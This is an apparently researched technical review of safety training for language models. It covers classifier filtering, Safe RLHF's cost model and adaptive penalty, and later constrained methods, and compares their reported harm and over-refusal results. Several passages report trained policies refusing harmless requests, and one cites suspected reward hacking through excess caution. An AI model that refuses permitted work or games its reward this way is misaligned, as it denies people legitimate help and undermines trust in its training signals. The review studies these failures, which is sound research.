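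Developers can also use a refusal label to check that the training answers to harmless prompts are not refusals, which can help keep the model from refusing such prompts. López-Ávila and colleagues first added 5,000 harmless examples straight from SafeChain, and the model refused 15.2% of XSTest's safe prompts. They then had Qwen3-8B answer nearly all the same prompts itself, and kept only the answers that WildGuard classified as compliance. Over-refusal fell to 5.2%, while harm rose modestly. The filtering may not explain the whole drop in over-refusal, because the source of the answers also changed.

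They also built 11,955 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and checked both the prompts and the answers with WildGuard. Adding these examples reduced over-refusal on XSTest, but the paper's text and a figure caption contradict each other on whether harm fell or rose.

The developer could also use a reward model to rate the helpfulness of the answers that pass the safety filter and keep the highest-rated one, which would rarely be a refusal. These experiments did not test that option.

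### Filtering compared with rewarding

In theory, a filter and a simple reward lead to the same place. When a policy maximises a reward r minus β times its drift from the starting model, the best possible policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

If r is 1 for an answer that passes the classifier and 0 for one that fails, training on r multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor. As β approaches zero, the probability of failing answers also approaches zero, and π approaches π₀⁺, the distribution that a filter produces. Among the answers that pass, neither filtering nor training on r changes the ratio of safe answers to harmful ones that the classifier missed.

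Filtering and reinforcement learning differ once the reward is more detailed than pass or fail. In their GRPO experiment, Lee and colleagues used the classifier's probability of "safe" as the reward and set β to 0.04. At the optimum of the objective above, this multiplies the odds of an answer that scores 0.99 against one that scores 0.94 by about 3.5. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would keep both. If curt refusals score 0.99 and careful full answers 0.94, the reward favours refusals, along with any harmful answers that the classifier scores just as high. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so the factor will differ in practice.

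Reinforcement learning samples new answers as the policy changes, so harmful answers that the classifier misses can become more common. A filter avoids this because it runs once, on answers from a fixed model. However, the filtered data become outdated as the policy changes. Repeating the cycle of sampling, filtering and training would keep the data current, but the policy could then adapt to the classifier's errors over successive rounds.

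Lee and colleagues compared the approaches on Qwen3-0.6B. The GRPO policy wrote eight answers to each prompt and received one reward from the safety classifier and another for formatting its reasoning correctly. They also tested self-distillation, which uses no safety classifier. In this method, the policy writes an answer and learns to match the token probabilities of a frozen copy of itself that is given the instruction to refuse.

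| Method | Role of the classifier | Harm and over-refusal average | Reasoning average | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 48.2% | 45.0% | – |
| ThinkSafe | Filter | 29.7% | 44.0% | 3.05 |
| ThinkSafe with a drift penalty on harmless prompts | Filter | 26.4% | 45.5% | 3.45 |
| GRPO | Reward | 37.0% | 45.7% | 21.3 |
| Self-distillation | None | 28.9% | 45.7% | 37.2 |

ThinkSafe reached a better safety average than GRPO in about a seventh of the time, even though GRPO's reward came from Llama Guard 3, the same classifier that measured harm. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering versus rewarding, because ThinkSafe's training answers came from a model that had been told to refuse, while the GRPO policy had to find refusals by itself. That instruction probably explains much of the gap, since self-distillation with the same instruction but no classifier did better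 than basic ThinkSafe on both averages. The comparison also covers only one very small model and one GRPO configuration. The safety average combines harm with over-refusal, so it doesn't show whether the GRPO model gave more harmful answers or refused more harmless requests.

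## Safe RLHF: a cost model as a constraint

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) sets a limit on harm and determines the penalty's weight during training, instead of filtering answers or subtracting a fixed penalty. The method, developed at Peking University, remains the standard example of a cost model in training.

### Separate judgements of helpfulness and harm

Annotators first read each answer with its question and label it safe or harmful. They check fourteen categories of harm, including hate speech, financial crime and animal abuse, and an answer counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. They then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the question is how to become a serial killer, a complete, well-organised answer wins on helpfulness and a refusal wins on harmlessness. If annotators had to pick a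 single better answer, each would have to decide how to weigh the two qualities, and they might decide differently.

Dai and colleagues tested this by also collecting single overall judgements on the answers from their first round of training. Annotators agreed with each other 61.65% of the time on the single judgement, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on harmlessness. In spot checks, the research team approved at least 90% of the separate judgements but fewer than 80% of the single ones. A policy trained on the single judgements became clearly more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF. Even with separate questions, the annotators, who had passed a screening test that admitted 70 of about 200 candidates, disagreed on about a third of the harmlessness comparisons.

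These judgements became the public PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. Llama Guard 3 detected only about a third of the harmful answers in the test drawn from this dataset.

### The cost model's loss

Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on the harmlessness comparisons and safety labels. Both started from LLaMA-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter language model, with the final next-token prediction layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

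For a pair of answers to one prompt, let a be the answer that annotators judged more harmful and b the other. Let c be the cost, and let u be +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The cost model minimises the average of

L = −log σ(c(a) − c(b)) − log σ(u_a · c(a)) − log σ(u_b · c(b))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The first term is the usual loss for learning from comparisons, and it is small when a costs much more than b. The other two terms are small when harmful answers have costs well above zero and safe answers have costs well below it.

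The comparison term depends only on the difference between the two costs, so it cannot determine where zero lies. Suppose annotators labelled both answers safe, and the cost model assigns a cost of 1 to answer a and −1 to answer b. The comparison term is 0.13 and the label terms add up to 1.63. Lowering both costs by 2, to −1 and −3, leaves the comparison term at 0.13 but cuts the label terms to 0.36. The label terms therefore push both costs below zero, and the comparison term preserves their order.

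Dai and colleagues show that the label terms are comparisons too. They imagine an answer on the border between safe and harmful, with a cost of zero. Labelling an answer harmful means judging it worse than this imagined one. For an answer with cost c, the cost model's probability for that judgement is σ(c − 0) = σ(c). A cost of 2 gives an 88% probability that the answer is worse than the borderline one, and a cost of −3 gives 5%. Nobody has to write the borderline answer, because the safety label supplies the result of the comparison.

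Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) object in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the comparisons can outweigh the labels, because k answers to a prompt give k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels. In their example, one very safe answer has a cost of −0.9, and annotators consistently judge a second safe answer to be more harmful. With about five answers, the best-fitting cost for the second answer rises to +0.1, which wrongly marks it as harmful.

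Their calculation counts each label once per answer, but the loss above includes both labels in every pair. The second answer then gets one push upwards from each comparison and one push downwards from its label. With the first answer fixed at −0.9, the two pushes balance where

σ(c) = σ(−0.9 − c)

which gives c = −0.45, however many pairs there are. The second answer stays on the safe side. A trained cost model can still misclassify safe answers, but this example does not show that the loss makes it do so.

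### Maximising reward below a cost limit

Dai and colleagues would ideally maximise helpfulness while keeping the cost of every answer at or below zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that for every possible answer, so they constrain the average instead:

maximise the average of r(x, y), subject to the average of c(x, y) ≤ ℓ

where ℓ is a limit that the developer chooses. Very safe answers can therefore offset harmful ones in the average. To enforce the limit, the method subtracts the cost from the reward with a Lagrange multiplier λ as its weight, so the policy is trained on r − λc.

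The table shows how λ changes which answer is best, using invented scores for three possible answers to one prompt.

| | Refusal | Safe, useful answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward r | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| Cost c | −3 | −1 | 3 |
| r − λc at λ = 0.25 | −0.25 | 2.25 | **3.25** |
| r − λc at λ = 1 | 2 | **3** | 1 |
| r − λc at λ = 2 | **5** | 4 | −2 |

The harmful answer is best when λ is below 0.5, the useful one between 0.5 and 1.5, and the refusal above 1.5. The refusal is best at high λ because its cost is lower than the useful answer's, even though both are safe. A cost model that gives refusals the lowest scores can therefore favour them long after the policy has stopped giving harmful answers.

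The limit ℓ also affects the outcome. If ℓ is 0, the useful answer satisfies the limit and λ stops rising, but if ℓ is −3, the useful answer breaks the limit and λ rises until the policy refuses. Dai and colleagues used a limit of 0 in their first round and −3 in the next two. Their cost model's scale differs from this example's, so the tighter limit did not necessarily force refusals, but it did require the average answer to be well inside the safe region.

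### How the multiplier and the policy change together

Training alternates between two updates. The policy writes answers, the reward and cost models score them, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that restricts how far each update can move the policy, makes answers with a high r − λc more likely. The multiplier then changes according to

ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · (average cost − ℓ)

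where α sets the step size and a moving average of recent scores supplies the average cost. In the third round, λ started at 1 and α was 0.04. If the average cost was −1, two points above the limit of −3, one update would raise λ to 1.08. If the average cost was −4, the update would lower λ to 0.96. Working with the logarithm keeps λ positive, and the extra factor of λ makes the relative change larger when λ is already large.

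Dai and colleagues also divide the policy's objective by 1 + λ. At λ = 1, reward and cost each get half the weight, and at λ = 3, the cost gets three quarters. Without this division, a rising λ would also make the policy's updates larger. They add a supervised loss on Alpaca's ordinary instruction data so that the policy still trains on general tasks during safety training.

In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) worked out what this procedure should converge to. For a fixed λ and a drift penalty β, the best policy follows the same formula as for a single reward, with r − λc in place of r. They proved that the average cost under this policy never rises as λ increases, so a simple search can find the smallest λ that meets a given limit. They tested this without training the policy, by sampling 20 answers to each prompt from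 a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and keeping the one with the highest r − λc.

| Limit on average cost | λ needed | Average cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No solution | – |

A slightly stricter limit requires ten times the weight λ when the limit is near the lowest cost the model can reach. A developer who sets the limit too low may drive λ so high that helpfulness hardly counts. Limits also don't transfer between models. Chittepu and colleagues used −4 for Llama and 0.8 for a Qwen model because the two had very different average costs before any safety adjustment. They trained their cost models on comparisons alone, so zero did not mark the border between safe and harmful as it does in Safe RLHF.

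### Three rounds from Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 instruction examples. About half of its answers to their test prompts were harmful, so the annotators had many contrasting answers to compare.

In each round, the current policy generated three to six different answers per prompt, and annotators judged them. The researchers then trained new reward and cost models before continuing to train the policy. Prompts in the first round came mostly from public safety datasets. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the latest policy by hand and added the prompts that had exposed weaknesses. One successful attack was a request for a Python program that used race to decide whether someone was a good government official. Another was a request to explain the advantages of restricting access to education.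 The three rounds produced the policies Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3.

The reward and cost models had the following accuracy on held-out judgements. The last column covers a separate pair of models, trained on balanced data from all three rounds and used only for evaluation.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost model: which answer is more harmful | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |
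| Cost model: safe or harmful | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |
| Reward model: which answer is more helpful | 78.13% | 75.73% | 77.32% | 73.95% |

The cost model's accuracy at classifying answers as safe or harmful fell by eleven percentage points after the first round, when the data began to include deliberate attacks and answers from a safer policy. The remaining harmful answers were probably less obvious. By the third round, the cost model misclassified about one answer in seven, and those errors directly affected the average that controls λ.

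Human annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Dai and colleagues also had people compare the models' answers in pairs and converted the results to Elo ratings, as used in chess. Beaver-v3 gained 363.86 points over Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 237.98 for harmlessness. By the standard Elo formula, it would win about 89% of helpfulness comparisons and 80% of harmlessness comparisons. When GPT-4 judged the answers, the gains were 244.91 points for helpfulness and 268.31 for harmlessness.

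Most of the harm reduction therefore does not depend on the cost model's scores, which makes the evidence better than what many later studies offer. However, the human judges were not fully independent, because the project's own crowdworkers labelled the final answers and the cost model had been trained on judgements collected in the same project. A different group with another definition of harm might have found a smaller improvement.

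### Fixed weights against an adaptive weight

To test whether the multiplier was worth using, Dai and colleagues trained policies on r − νc with seven fixed values of ν: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with Alpaca-7B's. Weights of 0.01 and 0.5 favoured helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and weights of 5 and above did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 produced more balanced policies, but Safe RLHF did better than either. The results appear only in a chart, without exact win rates.

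In theory, a fixed weight should be able to match the adaptive one. Chittepu and colleagues' result implies that the best policy under a cost limit is also the best policy for r − λc at one particular λ. A developer who knew that λ could use it from the start. The multiplier would then just be more convenient, because it finds the value in one run instead of seven.

Safe RLHF nevertheless beat every fixed weight tested, possibly because the best value lay between them. Changing the weight during training may also help in practice, because a policy that starts out harmful needs a stronger penalty than one that has become mostly safe.

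The penalty for drifting from the starting model may have differed as well. Safe RLHF applies half of this penalty to the reward and half to the cost before combining them and dividing by 1 + λ. This is equivalent to training on r − λc with a drift penalty of β(1 + λ)/2. The penalty is β at λ = 1 and 2β at λ = 3, so increasing the weight on cost also strengthens the pull towards the starting model. If the fixed-weight runs kept an ordinary penalty of β, a cost weight of 100 would far outweigh it, and the comparison would not isolate the effect of adapting the weight.

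The judge may also have favoured balanced policies. GPT-4's instructions for scoring harmlessness said that once an answer is safe, "it has to try to bring more helpful information". A policy that refuses too often would then lose points on both scales. Chittepu and colleagues found a similar problem with GPT-4o-mini, whose helpfulness and harmlessness scores had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver reward and cost models.

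Pandit and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about adaptive weights, using their own cost model and a penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit. With a weight that varied between 3 and 10, many answers to jailbreaks remained harmful. With a fixed weight of 30, all answers were rated safe, but many became much less helpful. Because the experiment changed both the size of the weight and how it was set, it is weak evidence about whether adapting the weight is a good idea. It does show that the weight needed to stop all measured harm can be far higher than the weight that keeps answers useful.

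### A plain classifier's score as the cost

Dai and colleagues also replaced the cost model with a safety classifier, using the classifier's raw score, before conversion to a probability, as the cost. This reduced harm much less than Safe RLHF, again as judged by GPT-4, though the paper shows the result only in a chart. They attribute the difference to the cost model being trained on both comparisons and safety labels. The comparisons give the policy a direction for improvement, while the multiplier can be adjusted using the labels, which indicate when the policy is safe enough.

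The explanation is plausible, since a classifier's score reflects confidence that an answer is harmful rather than how severe the harm is. The policy then earns little extra reward for moving from very harmful to slightly harmful answers. Alpaca-7B produced harmful answers about half the time, so many of the differences between its answers early in training were probably differences in severity.

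Llama Guard, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard are also trained on labels, so they should have the same weakness. Their much larger training sets help them separate safe answers from harmful ones, but more labels of the same kind do not show which of two harmful answers is worse. Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label adds one intermediate level. Raw scores spread out the most confident verdicts more than probabilities do (probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 correspond to raw scores of 4.6 and 6.9), but Dai and colleagues already used raw scores and still got the weaker result.

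The result also may not apply directly to current guard models. It concerns a single classifier from 2023, and today's guards may separate harmful from harmless answers much more accurately on jailbreaks and unfamiliar topics. Most policies that developers now train also start far less harmful than Alpaca-7B. When a policy rarely gives seriously harmful answers, recognising those few may matter more than ranking them.

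Pandit and colleagues provide some evidence that comparisons are not essential. They trained a classifier without comparisons, on 2,500 human-labelled answers, and used it as the cost with their fixed penalty. On 1,172 prompts, human judges found the resulting policy's answer more harmless than Safe RLHF's 677 times and less harmless 455 times, with 40 ties. They found it more helpful 602 times and less helpful 503 times. But the two methods differed in both the cost signal and the penalty, and Pandit and colleagues leave separating the two effects to future work. The prompts also came from their own test set.

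Replacing the cost model with a current guard model would also change the definition of harm, since even Qwen3Guard's F1 score on answers from PKU-SafeRLHF was only about 70.

### How far the original results carry

Dai and colleagues found no existing test that covered both helpfulness and safety, so they built one from prompts written for the fourteen harm categories, prompts from public datasets that they had kept out of training, and 10% of the prompts from each round of attacks. Many test prompts therefore resembled the training prompts in topic and style, and the 2.45% harm rate may not hold for other kinds of attack.

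The improvement was large partly because Alpaca-7B started with a harm rate of 53.08%. It had learned to follow instructions but had received little safety training. The same method could reduce harm less in a model like Qwen3-8B, which gave harmful answers to only 4.5% of StrongREJECT's requests before any extra training.

Besides applying the constraint, each of the three rounds added new human judgements, and the later rounds added prompts aimed at the policy's known weaknesses. Dai and colleagues did not train a comparison policy for three rounds with the same data and a fixed weight, so it is unknown how much the multiplier contributed to the fall in harmful responses from 53.08% to 2.45%.

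The largest gap in the evaluation is over-refusal, which Dai and colleagues did not test separately. The gain in helpfulness does not rule out over-refusal, because many of the test prompts were about dangerous subjects, where a thoughtful refusal can win a helpfulness comparison. When asked about the ideal murder weapon, Beaver-v3 declined at length, discussed the law and suggested contacting a crisis centre. An annotator could reasonably prefer this to Alpaca-7B's answer, but that preference would not show how Beaver-v3 would treat a novelist's question about poisons.

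### Later re-runs

Other researchers have since trained policies with Safe RLHF to compare it with newer methods. Their results broadly confirm that it reduces harm but differ on helpfulness.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) uses PPO trained on the helpfulness reward alone as a baseline and compares each policy's answers with those of the supervised model it started from.

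| | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, helpfulness only | 72.5% | 60.7% | 2.78 | −0.57 |
| Safe RLHF | 79.4% | 76.5% | 4.05 | −2.97 |

Training for helpfulness alone made the answers somewhat less harmful, and adding the cost constraint improved both the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. On these prompts, the two goals therefore conflicted less than is usually claimed.

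Chittepu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with the original Safe RLHF code. Safe RLHF gave the best combination of helpfulness and harmlessness of the methods they compared, whether scored with the combined Beaver models or with GPT-4o-mini. Their own method, which chooses among sampled answers without changing the policy, did not match it.

*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (Liang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) reports more mixed results across three models. Higher is better on every score, and the Beaver harmlessness score is the cost with its sign reversed.

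| Model trained with Safe RLHF | Helpfulness (Beaver) | Harmlessness (Beaver) | Helpfulness (GPT-4o) | Harmlessness (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.94 | 5.04 | 5.36 | 7.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.58 | 5.44 | 5.94 | 8.44 |
| Mistral-7B | −3.69 | 1.69 | 3.40 | 8.47 |

Llama-3.2-3B improved on both Beaver scales from its scores before safety training, which were 0.25 for helpfulness and −2.27 for harmlessness. The Mistral policy became very harmless according to GPT-4o but had the lowest helpfulness score of the five methods tested on that model. In a small human evaluation of four methods, Safe RLHF came second for harmlessness, with a win rate of 55.0%, and last for helpfulness, with 31.8%.

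Safe RLHF also takes a lot of compute. The developer has to train a reward model, a cost model and the policy (*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, 2025). Liang and colleagues needed 19 hours on eight H100 processors to train Llama-3.1-8B with Safe RLHF, compared with one hour for two methods based on direct preference optimisation.

Many of these comparisons rely on judges from the original project. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) uses the first-round Beaver reward and cost models for both training and evaluation, and acknowledges that their scores may be inaccurate on other data. It also uses GPT-4 to check 100 examples. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains with the combined Beaver models, which Liang and colleagues use as judges, as do Chittepu and colleagues.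 A policy trained with one of these models and scored by another may benefit from errors the two models share, because they were trained on overlapping or closely related data.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Liang and colleagues measured refusals on TruthfulQA, a set of harmless factual questions about common misconceptions. Llama-3.1-8B refused 21.2% of them after Safe RLHF. The paper gives no rate for the starting model, so the increase is unknown. However, two simpler methods applied to the same starting model produced refusal rates of 6.5% and 6.7%, so much of the difference probably comes from how Safe RLHF trains the policy. Liang and colleagues suspect reward hacking, in which the policy lowers its cost further by being overly cautious. The high rate is notable because TruthfulQA's questions, unlike XSTest's, are not designed to sound dangerous.

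Pandit and colleagues tested a Safe RLHF policy on XSTest. Human judges counted 221 correct answers to the benchmark's 250 safe prompts and 179 correct refusals of its 200 harmful ones. If the other 29 safe prompts drew refusals, the over-refusal rate was about 12%. Pandit and colleagues' own policy did only slightly better, with 225 correct answers to the safe prompts. The Safe RLHF policy also failed to refuse 21 harmful prompts, or about 10%, but the 2.45% harm rate came from a different set of prompts.

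They argue that the Safe RLHF cost model causes unnecessary caution by reacting to words like "lock picking" regardless of context. In one of their examples, an answer told a novelist to have the character call a locksmith, and the cost model classified it as unsafe. The model classified only 94 of 1,000 answers written by the Safe RLHF policy as safe, although human experts confirmed that at least 714 were.

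Taken at face value, the results mean that the cost model flagged more than 600 safe answers. But its rejection of nine tenths of its own policy's answers is hard to reconcile with Safe RLHF's training, which teaches the policy to lower this kind of score. The re-run in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* reached an average cost of −2.97, well on the safe side. A mismatch in scale, threshold or model version could explain the discrepancy. The human count of correct answers on XSTest does not depend on the cost model's threshold, so it is a more reliable measure of over-refusal.

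## Later methods that tighten the cost constraint

Safe RLHF limits the average cost, so answers with negative costs can offset harmful ones. Suppose a policy answers four prompts with costs of −3, −3, −3 and 6. The average is −0.75, which meets a limit of zero even though the fourth answer is clearly harmful. Once the policy is within the limit, the Lagrange multiplier falls, and training puts less weight on removing that answer. If negative costs are counted as zero, the average becomes 1.5, which exceeds the limit.

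Peng, Guo and colleagues call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. To test whether it happens, they picked training prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was already below zero, although nearly half of its answers had positive costs. Over five runs, Safe RLHF still left about a third of the answers in each batch harmful by the end of training, while their own method left only a few.

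### Penalising only the harmful answers

Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), maximises the average of

r(x, y) − λ · max(c(x, y), 0)

minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The average of max(c, 0) is zero only if no answer has a positive cost, so safe answers can't offset harmful ones.

At each step, the policy writes a batch of answers, and the cost model divides them into safe and harmful. Safe answers train the policy only to be more helpful. For harmful answers, the objective is (reward − λ × cost) / (1 + λ). The weight λ grows by a step size times the batch's average positive cost. With a step size of 0.1 and the four costs above, it would grow by 0.15. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, λ never falls. It could grow without limit, since a language model nearly always has some chance of writing a harmful answer. Peng and colleagues therefore capped it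 at 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for Llama-3.2-3B.

The change should also weaken the incentive to refuse. In the earlier example with three invented answers, Safe RLHF favoured the refusal (reward −1, cost −3) over the safe, useful answer (reward 2, cost −1) once λ exceeded 1.5. RePO penalises neither safe answer, so the useful one scores higher than the refusal at any λ. This depends on the cost model giving the useful answer a cost of zero or less. If it mistakenly gave that answer a cost of 0.5, the refusal would score higher whenever λ exceeded 6.

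The table compares RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO, which applies direct preference optimisation in separate stages for helpfulness and safety.

| Starting model | Method | Change in reward | Average cost | Harmful, by cost model | Harmful, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 56.0% | 76.3% |
| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 9.4% | 48.8% |
| | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 19.3% | 40.5% |
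| | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 3.9% | 28.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 58.4% | 78.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 23.3% | 54.1% |
| | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 46.3% | 75.1% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 8.5% | 31.4% |

The Llama policy trained with Safe RLHF illustrates the problem with averaging. Its average cost is far below zero, yet nearly a quarter of its answers fall on the harmful side. RePO has the lowest harm rate under both judges, the cost model and GPT-4o. However, the same cost model was also used to train the policies, and GPT-4o found several times as many harmful answers. Some of that gap comes from the prompts, because the cost model graded answers to the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, while GPT-4o mostly graded answers to 418 other prompts about hate speech, physical safety, controversial topics and malicious instructions.

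RePO and Safe RLHF differed in more than the rectified penalty, although Peng and colleagues treat their comparison as a test of the penalty alone. For Alpaca-7B, they used the published Safe RLHF and SACPO models instead of training their own. For Llama, they trained RePO at 2.5 times Safe RLHF's learning rate and multiplied RePO's reward term by 0.05 but left its cost term unscaled. They list no such scaling for Safe RLHF. These settings may account for some of RePO's extra safety. None of the test sets is designed to measure over-refusal, so it is also unknown whether RePO's advantage for useful answers appears in practice.

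### Constraining the whole distribution

Another way to stop safe answers from hiding harmful ones is to compare all of a policy's costs with those of its starting model, from lowest to highest. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, call their version Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). Let Q(q) be the cost that a share q of the policy's answers do not exceed, and Q₀(q) the same for the starting model. RAD maximises helpfulness subject to

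average over q of max(Q₀(q) − Q(q), 0) ≥ κ

where κ is the required improvement.

This constraint doesn't fully solve the problem, because it counts improvements and ignores deteriorations. Suppose the starting model's four costs are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the trained policy's are −3, −3, −3 and 6. The first three costs improve by 3, 4 and 5, which averages to 3 over all four answers. The policy therefore satisfies the constraint with κ = 3, although the cost of its worst answer has risen from 3 to 6. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee of lower risk holds only if such deteriorations disappear, but say they typically approach zero as training converges.

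They also let the developer give more weight to some parts of the distribution. If all the weight is on the worst quarter, the example fails because the only cost that counts has risen from 3 to 6.

The experiments covered seven RAD weightings on Qwen2.5-3B, with three runs each. According to the cost model used in training, 55% of the starting model's answers were safe, compared with 93% after Safe RLHF and 88% to 97% after RAD, depending on the weighting. The version that weighted only the worst costs reached 97%, but its answers earned lower helpfulness rewards than Safe RLHF's in most comparisons. RAD with equal weights reached 92%, so comparing whole distributions was not enough to improve on Safe RLHF.

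GPT-4o-mini then compared answers to HarmBench's harmful prompts, which the researchers had not used in training. The version with exponentially increasing weights was less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28.0% of prompts, more harmful on 19.9%, and tied on the rest. The equal-weight version was less harmful on 38.0% and more harmful on 39.8%. These results support giving more weight to the worst costs, though the advantage is modest. HarmBench doesn't measure whether the safer policies also refuse more harmless requests.

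### A statistical bound and a held-out test

Even if the average is the right thing to limit, a developer can only estimate it from a sample. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, set aside some prompts before training and test the finished policy on them. The developer first chooses an acceptable error rate δ, such as 10%. For m test answers with average cost c̄ and standard deviation s, the test computes an upper bound

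U = c̄ + t · s / √m

where t comes from Student's t distribution and is about 1.28 for δ = 10% and a large m. If U is above the limit, the procedure returns "No Solution Found" instead of the policy, and the developer can fall back on the original model.

Training uses a stricter constraint than Safe RLHF so that the policy is more likely to pass the test. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the requirement that the average cost plus K standard deviations stay within the limit. K is larger when the training batches or the test set is small. Training checks the policy many times, so without this extra margin the policy might appear to meet the limit by luck.

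Chittepu and colleagues prove that the procedure has a probability of at most δ of returning a policy whose true average cost exceeds the limit. The proof assumes that the test answers are independent and that their average is normally distributed, which is approximately true for large samples. They also describe a version that drops the normality assumption but requires scores with known bounds. Both versions assume that users will send the same kinds of prompts as in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee can weaken if harmful prompts become more common or users rephrase them to avoid detection, and leave this to future work.

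The guarantee still applies only to the average cost, so harmless answers can offset harmful ones. Suppose a quarter of a policy's answers have a cost of 6 and the rest have a cost of −3. With 20 test answers in those proportions, U is 0.44 and the policy fails. With 4,000, U is −0.67 and the policy passes because the average is estimated more precisely, even though a quarter of the answers are still harmful.

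The stricter training constraint offers some protection, because harmful outliers raise the standard deviation. With batches of 64 answers and 4,000 test prompts, the formula for K gives about 0.69, so the same costs would score 1.9, well above zero. But unusually safe answers also raise the standard deviation, so the constraint penalises harm imprecisely.

In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B and δ = 10%, the procedure never returned a policy that exceeded the cost limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 trials without a failure would occur only about 4% of the time, so the result fits the theory. But every trained policy passed the safety test, so the trials don't show whether the test would reject a bad one. In a separate experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, with only one run per limit, Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while the new method met all five.

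In GPT-4 evaluations on 100 test prompts, the new method's Llama policy also beat Safe RLHF's, by 55 to 30 for helpfulness and 46 to 29 for harmlessness. This is better evidence than the cost scores because training did not use GPT-4. The results do not show refusals of harmless requests separately.

### A retrained cost model and a fixed penalty

Pandit and colleagues kept the limit on average cost but replaced the adaptive multiplier. Their method, Certifiable Safe RLHF, maximises

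J_R − λ · max(J_C − d, 0)

where J_R is the average reward, J_C the average cost, d the limit and λ a fixed weight. The formula resembles RePO's, but it rectifies the average instead of each answer's cost. For the four costs at the start of this section and a limit of zero, RePO's penalty is 1.5λ, while this one is zero. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their objective enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)". They argue that a constraint on every possible answer would make training brittle, because it would focus on the single worst violation. That objection has less force against RePO, which averages the positive costs.

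Their cost scores run from 0 to 1, which limits how far safe answers can offset harmful ones in the average. If the average is at most 0.1, no more than 20% of answers can score 0.5 or higher. Safe RLHF's scores have no lower bound, so a low average doesn't limit the share of answers with high cost scores.

The "certifiable" part of the name comes from a theorem about the penalty. Let π̂ be the policy that maximises the penalised objective, v the amount by which it exceeds the limit, and π* the best policy within the limit. Since π* pays no penalty,

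J_R(π̂) − λv ≥ J_R(π*)

and therefore v ≤ (J_R(π̂) − J_R(π*)) / λ. If rewards lie between −R and R, the two averages can differ by up to 2R, so the violation is at most 2R/λ. Pandit and colleagues state a bound of R/λ, which is too small by a factor of two if rewards can take both signs.

Either bound may be too loose to help. If rewards ranged from −10 to 10 and λ were 30, the policy could exceed the limit by 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact optimum. Pandit and colleagues say they use a moderate λ without calculating it from R, so the evidence for their method's safety comes from the experiments.

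They built the new cost model by fine-tuning the last six layers of Llama-2-7B-chat and adding a classification layer. The training answers included safe ones with alarming words, such as an educational discussion of ethical hacking, to teach the model not to react to keywords. They labelled any answer that could assist misuse as unsafe, whatever the user's intent. This simplifies labelling, but useful answers to legitimate questions could be labelled unsafe.

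On 120 new jailbreak prompts, the cost model classified 14 of the new policy's answers as unsafe, compared with 98 of Safe RLHF's. The new policy had trained against this cost model, so the comparison favours it. In the human comparisons described earlier, the new policy beat Safe RLHF's on harmlessness by a much smaller margin. Against SACPO, it won 554 harmlessness comparisons and lost 509, a difference that could be due to chance.

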